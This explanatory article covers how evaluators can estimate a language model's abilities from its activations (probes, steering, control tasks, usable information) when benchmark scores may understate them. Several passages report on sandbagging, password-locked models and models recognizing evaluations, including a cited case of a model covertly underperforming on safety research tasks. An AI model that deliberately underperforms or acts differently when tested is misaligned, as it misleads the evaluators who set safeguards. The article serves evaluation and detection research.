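# Measuring what an AI model can do from its internals when test scores cannot be trusted

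## Why a low benchmark score does not settle what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as solve mathematics problems or find flaws in software. Evaluators usually give the model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and report the share it answers correctly. AI developers base safety measures on these results, and Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who underestimates a dangerous capability may release the model with too few safeguards. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, examine the numbers a model computes between reading a question and answering it. An evaluator who has reason to doubt a score can use the same methods to look for an ability that the answers did not show.

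Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model can keep track of what other people believe. She uses a psychological test that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also applies to such models. In the test, Maxi has chocolate in the blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to the green one while he is away. The model has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know the chocolate was moved. The evaluator writes 100 stories like this, each with two possible answers, and the model gets 52 right, when guessing would get about 50.

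### What can lie behind the score

A model may score low on a benchmark because it lacks the ability, or because the prompt or answer format failed to bring the ability out. It may also have recognized that it was being tested and behaved differently as a result, or held back, either because someone trained it to or as a strategy of its own.

A low score sometimes does mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract could explain that, so researchers taught Nim American Sign Language instead. He picked up some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar. Since he failed even when he did not have to speak, a missing ability became the better explanation.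 It is harder to reach that conclusion about a language model, because evaluators cannot try every prompt. As Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, some prompt that nobody has found might still produce good answers.

A model can fail an ordinary test for reasons other than bad wording. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on English grammar. In one version, models had to reply with 1 or 2 to indicate which sentence was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The other version compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The two methods disagreed, and models often did better on the probability comparison, because answering the question also requires skill at judging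 sentences, which has little to do with knowing the grammar.

A model can also fail a task because it runs out of computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone putting glow sticks into jars had to get larger jars. After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" the higher probability, but after more repetitions it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". One mechanism can also interfere with another. For example, small networks that have already learned a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can still do badly on new problems for a while because of answers they memorized earlier in training.

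It is easier to show that models recognize tests than to show that this changes their scores. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. The models' AUCs were between 0.76 and 0.89, where AUC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random ordinary one, and 0.5 is guessing. Models often recognize a test without saying so, so counting the transcripts in which they mention one underestimates recognition. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites such a count, roughly 9 percent, for one alignment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

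It is much less clear how models behave once they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing a model's test awareness changed its safety-relevant behavior, by amounts and in directions that differed between models. In contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, this has little effect on what they do. Most of this work concerns safety behavior, so it applies only loosely to the Maxi stories. Recognizing a test could even raise a model's capability score, since the model could use that knowledge to cheat.

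A model sandbags when it performs below its ability on a test, either as its own strategy or because a developer trained it to. Greenblatt and colleagues trace the term to competitive sports, where a player performs below their real level to gain an advantage later. Training can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention shallow attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and training against refusals that leaves the model doing a task badly instead of openly declining it. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, treats it as possible that models lower their performance on dangerous-capability tests, on human instruction or by their own choice. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a case in a current OpenAI model in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research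 Tasks*. Such underperformance does not by itself show a motive.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists faced the same problem long before language models existed. They distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does, using a pair of terms the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Firestone gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Yet when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They know that things fall and lack only the motor control to act on that knowledge.

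Millière and Rathkopf avoid arguing about whether machines "know" anything by defining performance as how closely behavior matches some standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They also complain that people apply this distinction to language models almost only in one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a high score overstates competence, as it does when a student cheats, but seldom ask whether a low score understates it, as it does when a student knows the material and panics.

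Some image generators provide an unusually clear example of a model having an ability that it doesn't show when prompted. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which they had never seen. For part of training, the models failed when prompted for these, but the researchers could still make them draw a small blue circle by intervening directly on their internal representations. This is a toy setting, and the paper describes the claim that large models acquire abilities in the same way as a hypothesis.

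A real objection to this argument is that "ideal conditions" is so loosely defined that an evaluator could blame every failure on the conditions and never find that a model lacks an ability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many cognitive scientists doubt there is an absolute gap between competence and performance even in humans. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) found no generally accepted framework for studying competence in language models.

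Greenblatt and colleagues offer a workable definition that restricts which prompts count. They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across representative inputs, and possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. They admit that the definition leaves out abilities that a little further training would easily bring out, which matters if an attacker can train the model.

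So a claim about a capability should state the conditions it covers. Capability here means what a model can do under a stated range of conditions, rather than what it does on one test. Elicitation is any attempt to get a model to show its full ability by prompting it, fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or changing its internal computation.

### What the evaluator can look at inside

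Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. The vectors at each layer are called the model's activations. The network uses those from the last layer to compute a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next.

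After the Maxi story, the tokens that matter are "blue" and "green", and the logit margin is the score for "blue", the right answer, minus the score for "green". If "blue" gets 4.0 and "green" gets 4.5, the margin is −0.5, and a model that always picks the higher score says "green" and fails. But the conversion from scores to probabilities is exponential, and "blue" still has 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38 percent, of the probability that the two tokens share. An evaluator who marks only the answer gives this model the same mark as one that gives "blue" 1 percent. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes as far as to define a model's competence by the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance by the answers it gives to prompts.

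The evaluator has more to work with at the earlier stages of the computation, before the model produces its output. An internal measure is any quantity she computes from a model's activations or weights (the numbers set during training) and treats as evidence of a capability.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Here the evaluator would collect activations from many stories, label each story with the cupboard where Maxi believes the chocolate is, and train a probe to predict that label. She would train a second probe to predict where the chocolate really is. If both probes are accurate on stories they were not trained on, the model distinguishes Maxi's belief from the facts, which is the distinction the test is about.

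A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers link to a concept. For example, activations might extend further along a "this character missed something" direction in stories where somebody left the room. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the Maxi case, it might consist of parts that detect Maxi's absence, parts that retain the old location and parts that pass that location to the answer.

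Ablation means removing or zeroing part of the model's internal computation to see what changes. The evaluator could zero the direction she thinks represents Maxi's belief. If the model then answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, but still answers correctly where the chocolate is, she has some reason to think she was right about the direction. Activation steering means changing the activations during a run, usually by adding a vector, to change the output. She could shift the encoded belief from blue to green and check whether the answer changes to match.

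Information is encoded if researchers can decode it from the model's activations, but it counts as used only if removing or altering it changes the output in the expected way. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work relevant to Maxi's case, in which Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied two fairly small models. Probes separately decoded the protagonist's belief and the true state of affairs, and steering along the probes' directions changed the models' performance on belief tasks.

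Models sometimes encode information that does not reach their answers. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested how well probes of 11 models, and the models' own answers, could tell tests from ordinary use. A Llama model with one billion parameters had the strongest probe signal, an AUC of 0.873, but its answers were right only 50.8 percent of the time. The model often failed to produce a valid answer, but this apparent formatting problem cannot explain the whole gap because the accuracy figure counts only valid answers.

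Measuring what a model can do from its internals requires access that outside evaluators often lack. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls this white-box access and says its main drawback is that access to activations makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model.

### How capable, and is it hiding something?

An evaluator needs a trusted result, called the criterion, to check a new internal measure against. The benchmark score cannot be the criterion because it is what is in doubt. Greenblatt and colleagues built a substitute, the password-locked model, which is trained to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it does not. A locked model would do badly on the Maxi stories until the evaluator added the password, and then do well. Since the password gives no help with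 the task, the good score shows that the model had the ability all along, and a working internal measure should detect it without the password. The lock is artificial, and Taylor and colleagues caution that an ability hidden this way may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals for reasons of its own.

How capable a model is and whether it is hiding something are separate questions. With a perfect lie detector, an evaluator could learn that a score of 52 was untrustworthy, but not whether the true figure was 60 or 95. A good estimate of the model's ability would be useful even if she never learned why the score was low. Taylor and colleagues draw a similar distinction between elicitation, which aims to recover a model's true level whatever the cause of the shortfall, and detection, which must also avoid flagging models that aren't hiding anything.

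Most research on model internals prompted by distrust of test scores looks for concealment, such as signs of deception or signs that the model has recognized a test. Less research uses internals to measure how much of an ability a model has. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), one example, reports that language models did better on an internal measure of linguistic knowledge than on tasks that drew on the same knowledge. Training them to follow instructions improved the task results but hardly changed the internal measure. Van Duijn and colleagues surveyed several cognitive abilities and found that evidence from interventions is scarce and mostly limited to small models and narrow tasks.

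The evaluator whose model scored 52 therefore starts by stating which capability she means and under what conditions. She then checks whether the model's activations contain the relevant information and whether the model uses it. Next, she examines circuits, features and the effects of steering, and checks separately for signs that the model is holding back. She tests her measures on models whose ability she already knows before she compares models or combines the internal evidence with the scores into an estimate.

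## Stating what the internal measure is meant to measure

The evaluator whose model got 52 of the 100 Maxi stories right wants to know whether it can predict what a person with a false belief will do. She has to state her conditions, and could write the claim down in any of these four ways:

| What the evaluator allows | The claim |
|---|---|
| Her own prompt | With this prompt, the model names the right cupboard in at least 90 of 100 new stories. |
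| Any prompt | Some prompt that does not explain how to solve the stories gets the model to 90. |
| Light fine-tuning | After training on 50 solved stories, the model gets to 90 on new ones. |
| Altered activations | One fixed change to the activations, the same for every story, gets the model to 90. |

The score of 52 counts against the claim about her own prompt and leaves the other three open. Which of them matters depends on who will have access to the model. A company that offers a model through a website mainly has to worry about prompts, but if a model's weights are public, anyone with the skill can retrain or steer it.

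*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, gives an early definition of capability that allows all of these conditions. A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or by "model surgery", as long as the technique draws on abilities the model already has. It also counts as capable if it can do a second task that requires the first. In one experiment, the researchers showed Codex three solved problems before each new one. Codex wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, so the researchers concluded that it could write better code than it did after the buggy examples.

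Both parts of this definition assume some knowledge of the model's internals. An evaluator can't tell whether fine-tuning drew on an existing ability unless she has some idea of what was in the model before. She also can't be sure that one task requires another unless she knows how the model does the first. For example, a model might write a convincing story about a deceived husband by recombining plots from its training data, without keeping track of what the husband believes.

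*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, defines a model's capability on task X under given conditions as P(X = 1 | do(A = a)), the probability of success when the experimenter sets the information that X depends on to state a. The experimenter can supply no information ("natural capability"), correct information ("intrinsic capability") or false information ("resilience capability"). Suppose the score on the Maxi stories rose from 52 to 95 once the prompt stated that Maxi hadn't seen the move. That would mean the model could reason from a false belief but had trouble working out who holds one.

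### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024) say in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that machine learning researchers usually assume a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. They object that a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose the first cupboard mentioned in every Maxi story happens to be the one where Maxi left the chocolate. A model that always names the first cupboard would score 100 without tracking anybody's beliefs. Harding and Sharadin give the real example of BERT, a language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely through simple tricks such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

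"What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?" defines a model as having a capability if it "would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". A model tries to do X, in this sense, when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model has a will. The full definition requires some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, under which the model's attempts reliably succeed across a range of questions.

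They also propose a behavioral test of whether a model is trying to do the task. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and should stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to always say 57 would fail the first half of the test. The evaluator discards outputs that aren't attempts and checks how often the rest are right. With the Maxi stories, she could let Maxi watch the chocolate being moved, which should change the answer, or replace the chocolate with a toy, which shouldn't.

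Distinguishing whether a model tries from whether it would succeed helps in interpreting low scores, because a low score is little evidence of inability if the model didn't attempt the task. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human feedback to avoid harmful output mostly makes it try less often, without changing how well it does when it tries. They admit that a perfect version of this training would be a difficult case for their view. If no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

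A model that holds back can also pass the behavioral test. If it works out the right cupboard and then names the other one, its answers still change and stay the same when they should. An evaluator would notice if it did this every time, because it would score far below chance and "naming the wrong cupboard" would predict its answers better. But a model that mixed right and wrong answers to score near 50 might leave no pattern to find. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior can't always settle which explanation is best, and say that researchers may need to look inside the model and intervene on its representations. They also allow the standard of success to apply to internal states, so an evaluator could require the model to represent Maxi's belief. She should record that as a separate claim from the claim that the model names the right cupboard.

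An evaluator also has to decide what counts as the same model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and weights, and treat content filters, prompts and sampling settings as conditions it runs under. By this definition, a fine-tuned model is a new model, and its success after a little training is only indirect evidence about the old one. A steered model is arguably new too, because steering changes the function the network computes.

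### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score never directly measures capability. Evaluators infer the capability from the score, and the inference depends on a theory of what being capable means, a theory they rarely state.

Most evaluators report the average share of correct answers. Jo and Wilson trace this to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, φ = θ + ε. The error must average zero and be unrelated to ability. This assumption is reasonable for a student who sometimes misreads a question, but language models make systematic errors that depend on wording, settings and context. If the answer format interferes with the model's answers in every Maxi story, adding a thousand more stories will not correct the average.

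The same answers mean something different under other theories. In item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability, the question's difficulty and how informative the question is. Cognitive diagnostic models break ability into separate skills. In one version, a test-taker who has every skill a question needs gets it right except for an occasional slip, and anyone else can only guess. If a Maxi story requires both tracking beliefs and following the answer format, a model that lacks either skill will get about half the stories right, so the evaluator can't tell from a score of 52 which one is missing.

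Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the results of seven small open models on eight tasks. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way, but one model with equal accuracy on two tasks got a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Estimates of social reasoning depended even more on the theory. When they added world knowledge as a separate skill, the models' social reasoning scores rose markedly, because missing knowledge could now account for some of the models' failures.

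The same argument applies to internal measures. A probe that is 90 percent accurate shows that Maxi's belief is easy to decode at some layer, but predicting how well the model will answer from that result requires a further theory. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators fill in a card stating what a higher score means, how the task is structured, which sources of variation they held fixed and whether other plausible theories lead to the same conclusion. They argue that even a quick number meant only to guide a developer's work depends on assumptions, which cause problems once other people use the number to support claims about progress or safety.

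### Behavior, mechanism or hidden quantity

People who agree on the conditions can still disagree about what makes a capability claim true. On the strictest view, a capability is a pattern of behavior, and anything researchers find inside the model is at most a clue. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a behavioral definition, under which a problem is out of a model's reach if the model fails all of, say, 128 attempts. A model with success rate p fails them all with probability (1 − p)^128, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 2.3 percent. A problem is within reach if the success rate is clearly above zero. For the Maxi stories, the rate would have to be clearly above one half, because a model could get half the answers right by guessing. Other behavioral definitions are based on how a model ranks right and wrong answers rather than on which one it gives.

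Defining capability by behavior has much in its favor. People care about capabilities because of what models might do, and a mechanism that could never affect behavior would neither help nor harm anyone. Internal measures also get much of their credibility from behavior, since one good reason to think that a direction represents Maxi's belief is that changing it changes the model's answer. And someone who defines capability this way doesn't have to trust a single benchmark. She can count behavior on any prompt and use the internals to decide which prompts to try next. But it is hard for her to show that an ability is absent. The 128 failures cover one prompt and one set of sampling settings, and a model that holds back can fail every time.

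*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as having a capability if, for every input in a stated domain, a linear readout (roughly, a weighted sum of activations) at some layer gives the correct result, whatever the model finally outputs. The definition includes a domain because a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers correctly, for example, gives wrong sums for larger ones.

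Their experiments show why someone might trust a mechanism over a failed test. They trained small transformers to count letters, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. Some of the new data always had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could count the "a"s and add one. These models became bad at counting "a", and an evaluator who relied on the test would have concluded that the ability was gone. But a probe could still read the number of "a"s from their activations. When the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old performance and made the models worse at the new task.

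Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, the share of stories with twists had risen from 12 to 56 percent in one of these models. In a comparison model whose original training contained no twists, it had risen from 12 to 31 percent.

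Knowing the mechanism can also show that a high score overstates a model's ability. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically when one computes the answer soundly and the other uses a brittle shortcut. The model that always names the first cupboard will fail when the story is told in a different order.

Letter counting is an easy case, though, because the readout is itself the answer to the task and the researchers knew what they had taught the models. In the Maxi task, representing his belief is only part of the ability. The model also has to infer from that belief where he will look, and if it can't, finding the belief does not show that the failed test was wrong. An internal finding can justify rejecting a test result only if it covers every step from question to answer, or if there is other evidence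 that the remaining steps work.

A third approach treats a capability as a quantity that can't be observed directly, and behavior and internals as separate sources of evidence about it. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes an agent that fails to find a reward in a 3D environment. The agent might not represent that hidden objects still exist, or it might have a poor memory or be bad at navigating. An evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from one failure, but she can from a pattern of results across tasks with different demands. The paper uses only behavior, but an evaluator could add internal measures to the same kind of inference. She would then have to state how much error she expects in the test and in the probe, and neither would automatically override the other. The approach depends on correct assumptions about which abilities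 there are, as the social reasoning scores showed.

An internal finding also has to be good enough to count as evidence. Lee and colleagues require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Suppose the evaluator claims that a certain direction represents where Maxi believes the chocolate is. To make it falsifiable, she has to name a result that would refute it, such as the model's answer staying the same when she reverses the direction. To show it is reproducible, she has to get the same result in repeated runs and in stories unlike the ones she started with. To show it is predictive, she has to use it to correctly predict behavior she hasn't tested yet, for example that the model will answer wrongly when someone phones Maxi to tell him about the move.

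Lee and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". They imagine training data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that turns on for these people could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the system picks the gender from the profession, which would be a bias, but if it represents "male", there may be no bias. Researchers can tell which it represents only by testing examples unlike the training data. Lee and colleagues also cite a case from real models, in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

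The position paper rates four families of methods against its three standards, and none clearly meets all three. Probes do best on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they are a good reason not to settle a dispute on an internal finding alone.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the evaluator writes down her conditions. If she allows altered activations, even a strict behaviorist has reason to look for the mechanism, because it shows where to intervene. If she wants to know what users will get from the model, someone who defines capability by mechanism still has to try prompts. Treating internals as one source of evidence suits her best, since she doesn't yet know whether her test or her probe is less reliable.

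### Where the labels come from

Internal evidence may depend on the doubtful test it is meant to check, which would make it of little use as a check. Researchers train probes on labeled examples of the task, and often trace circuits using examples that the model gets right. A probe and a test might therefore agree only because both were built from the same examples. How serious this problem is depends on whether the labels are based on facts about the world or on the model's own answers.

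The evaluator wrote the Maxi stories, so she knows where Maxi believes the chocolate is. If she trains her probe on that label, a bad answer format or deliberate wrong answers can't corrupt the label. They could still affect the activations, since a model that isn't attempting the task may process the story differently. The probe also depends on her idea of the ability and her choice of stories. If the cupboard where Maxi left the chocolate always comes first, a probe meant to detect his belief may instead detect the first cupboard, and testing it on new stories with the same flaw won't reveal the mistake.

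A second danger of using labels from the world is that the probe may learn to do the task itself. The activations might encode who was in the room and where the chocolate was at each point, and a powerful enough probe could work out Maxi's belief from these even if the model never does. Jain and colleagues guarded against this in the story experiment by also probing models that had never been trained on twists, which showed how well a probe could do when the model lacked the ability. Their letter-counting result raises a similar concern, because they used the correct counts to choose which neurons to delete, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons seems unlikely to have created a counting mechanism.

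Labels taken from the model's own answers depend on the behavior that is in doubt. Suppose the evaluator compares the activations in the 52 stories the model got right with those in the 48 it got wrong. If the model was guessing, any difference she finds is noise. If it was giving wrong answers on purpose, she may find a signal for when it did so, which is worth knowing but doesn't measure its ability to track beliefs. If she traces a circuit only on correct answers, she will miss an ability that the model never shows. These labels are better suited to explaining how the model arrived at its answers.

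The evaluator can easily mix the two without noticing. She might label every story with what Maxi actually believes, then keep only the stories the model answered correctly because she assumes it understood those. If the model always names the first cupboard, even though she varied the order, she will keep only the stories in which the first cupboard is the right answer. That restores the coincidence she varied the order to remove. She should choose the stories for her probe before she looks at the model's answers. The probe will still share any flaws in the test's design, but its labels and choice of stories will not depend on the answers she distrusts.

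## Reading information out of activations with probes

The evaluator can now train a probe to predict, from the model's activations, which cupboard Maxi believes the chocolate is in. Interpreting the probe's score is harder than training it. A high score can come from clues in the wording or from what the probe itself has learned, rather than from what the model represents. Even a sound result may add nothing to what the model's output scores already show.

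### Fitting a probe

A network computes a vector for every token at every layer, so an 80-token story produces 2,400 vectors in a 30-layer model, and the evaluator has to pick one. Researchers often use the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole story and is about to answer, or they use the answer token itself. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) used both positions with models that judged whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The last token also allows a check on the setup. If every prompt ends with the same token, its vector is identical across prompts until the first layer mixes in information from other tokens. A probe trained on the vector before that layer should therefore get an AUC of 0.5, as it did in this paper.

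A researcher can't know in advance which layer to use, so she tries them all. In the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues studied, the probe's AUC stayed at or below 0.60 through layer 4 and reached 0.95 by layer 16. The model seems to compute the answer partway through the network.

The usual probe is logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the probability that Maxi believes in the blue cupboard. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the right labels. But h usually contains thousands of numbers, and with only 100 stories a linear classifier can almost always find weights that fit the labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them at random. The evaluator needs more stories, and she should add a penalty on large weights (regularization) and score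 the probe only on stories it wasn't trained on.

Those test stories should differ in kind from the training stories. Suppose she writes 1,200 stories by putting different names and objects into 30 plots. If she splits them at random, versions of every plot will end up in both the training and test sets, and the probe may do well by recognizing plots. Villuri and colleagues had 30 logical structures, so they trained on 29, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested on all 30.

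Choosing the best of many probes can also inflate the score. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) point out that the number of probes grows quickly. With 30 layers, two token positions and five penalty strengths, the evaluator would train 300 probes, and the best score would be partly due to luck. She can avoid this by using only the training plots to choose the layer. When Villuri and colleagues did so, they picked layer 18 in all 30 rounds for the smallest model, and the score barely changed.

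She should report the result as an AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold used to separate blue from green. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses probes to measure how much factual knowledge a model retains, reports the average score that the probe gives to correct answers. A probe that rated every answer as correct would also have a high average, but its AUC would be near 0.5.

The AUC needs a confidence interval, which is commonly computed with the bootstrap. She redraws the test stories at random with replacement, say 2,000 times, computes the AUC each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Stories that share a plot tend to succeed or fail together, so she should redraw whole plots, keeping each plot's stories together. Otherwise the interval would be too narrow, because she would be treating 1,200 related stories as independent.

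### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Even on new stories, some of the ability that the evaluator credits to the model may belong to the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a test for this using ELMo, an early language model. Probes trained to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations had reached about 97 percent accuracy. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same label wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They call predicting these labels a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

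| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real labels. But the network with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels and made it much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

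Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the raw words, which makes it easier for a probe to identify a word and guess its usual part of speech. When they put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3 percent, so that accuracy required no learned grammar beyond what the word vectors held.

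A control task should preserve the shortcut the evaluator is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover an answer when researchers copied them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by telling early ones from late ones. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

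For the Maxi stories, the evaluator could randomly assign a cupboard to each character's name as a label, so that all stories about Maxi have one label and all stories about Anna have another. If her probe predicts these random labels nearly as well as it predicts beliefs, it can memorize names, and she should restrict it further before trusting it.

Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in the control task, so the ideal probe for the control task just memorizes each word's label. Accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task therefore measure different skills. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that got 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. This gap, called selectivity,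 was the worst of any probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests showed the opposite. Selectivity counts every correct answer on the control task against the probe, although the probe may get them right because the activations make words easy to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, including the bits needed to describe the probe itself. A property then counts as better encoded if a simple probe can extract it. This method does not need random labels, but its result is harder to explain to someone who has to act on it. The evaluator can treat low selectivity as a warning, but high selectivity does not show how much of an ability the model has.

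### Information that a simple probe can use

There is a more basic reason to restrict the probe. The model computes its activations from the story, and in standard information theory, processing data never adds information about anything else. By that measure, even a perfect model's activations contain no more information about Maxi's belief than the story does, so it is hard to see what a probe could discover.

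Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure only the information that a limited observer can use. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a person reading the encrypted text learns nothing. Decrypting the messages therefore adds a great deal of usable information, even though it adds none in the standard sense.

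To define this, Xu and colleagues fix a set V of prediction rules that the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise, −log p(y), that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that a rule achieves without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Suppose Maxi believes the object is in the blue cupboard in half of the stories. Without the story, the best prediction is 50–50, which gives a surprise of 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives the correct cupboard a probability of 0.9 in every story, the surprise falls to −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The activations then contain about 0.85 bits of usable information about Maxi's belief. A linear classifier that sees only which words a story contains might get close to zero bits, because every story mentions both cupboards.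 The difference between these two amounts is the usable information the model added by processing the story.

The result always depends on V, the family of probes allowed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear way can contain a lot of information about it but very little that a linear probe can use. More powerful probes create the opposite problem. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialized network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. They recommend the simplest probe that works and warn that a probe's failure does not show that a property is not encoded.

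Researchers often subtract a baseline from a probe's score, but this can hide what the model adds. Imagine activations that encode a word's part of speech only where the word alone doesn't settle it, as with "love". A probe on these activations would do worse than a probe on the bare words, because most words are unambiguous, and the subtraction would suggest that the model had added nothing. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving both probes the baseline B. One probe also sees the activations φ, and the other sees zeros in their place:

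Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]).

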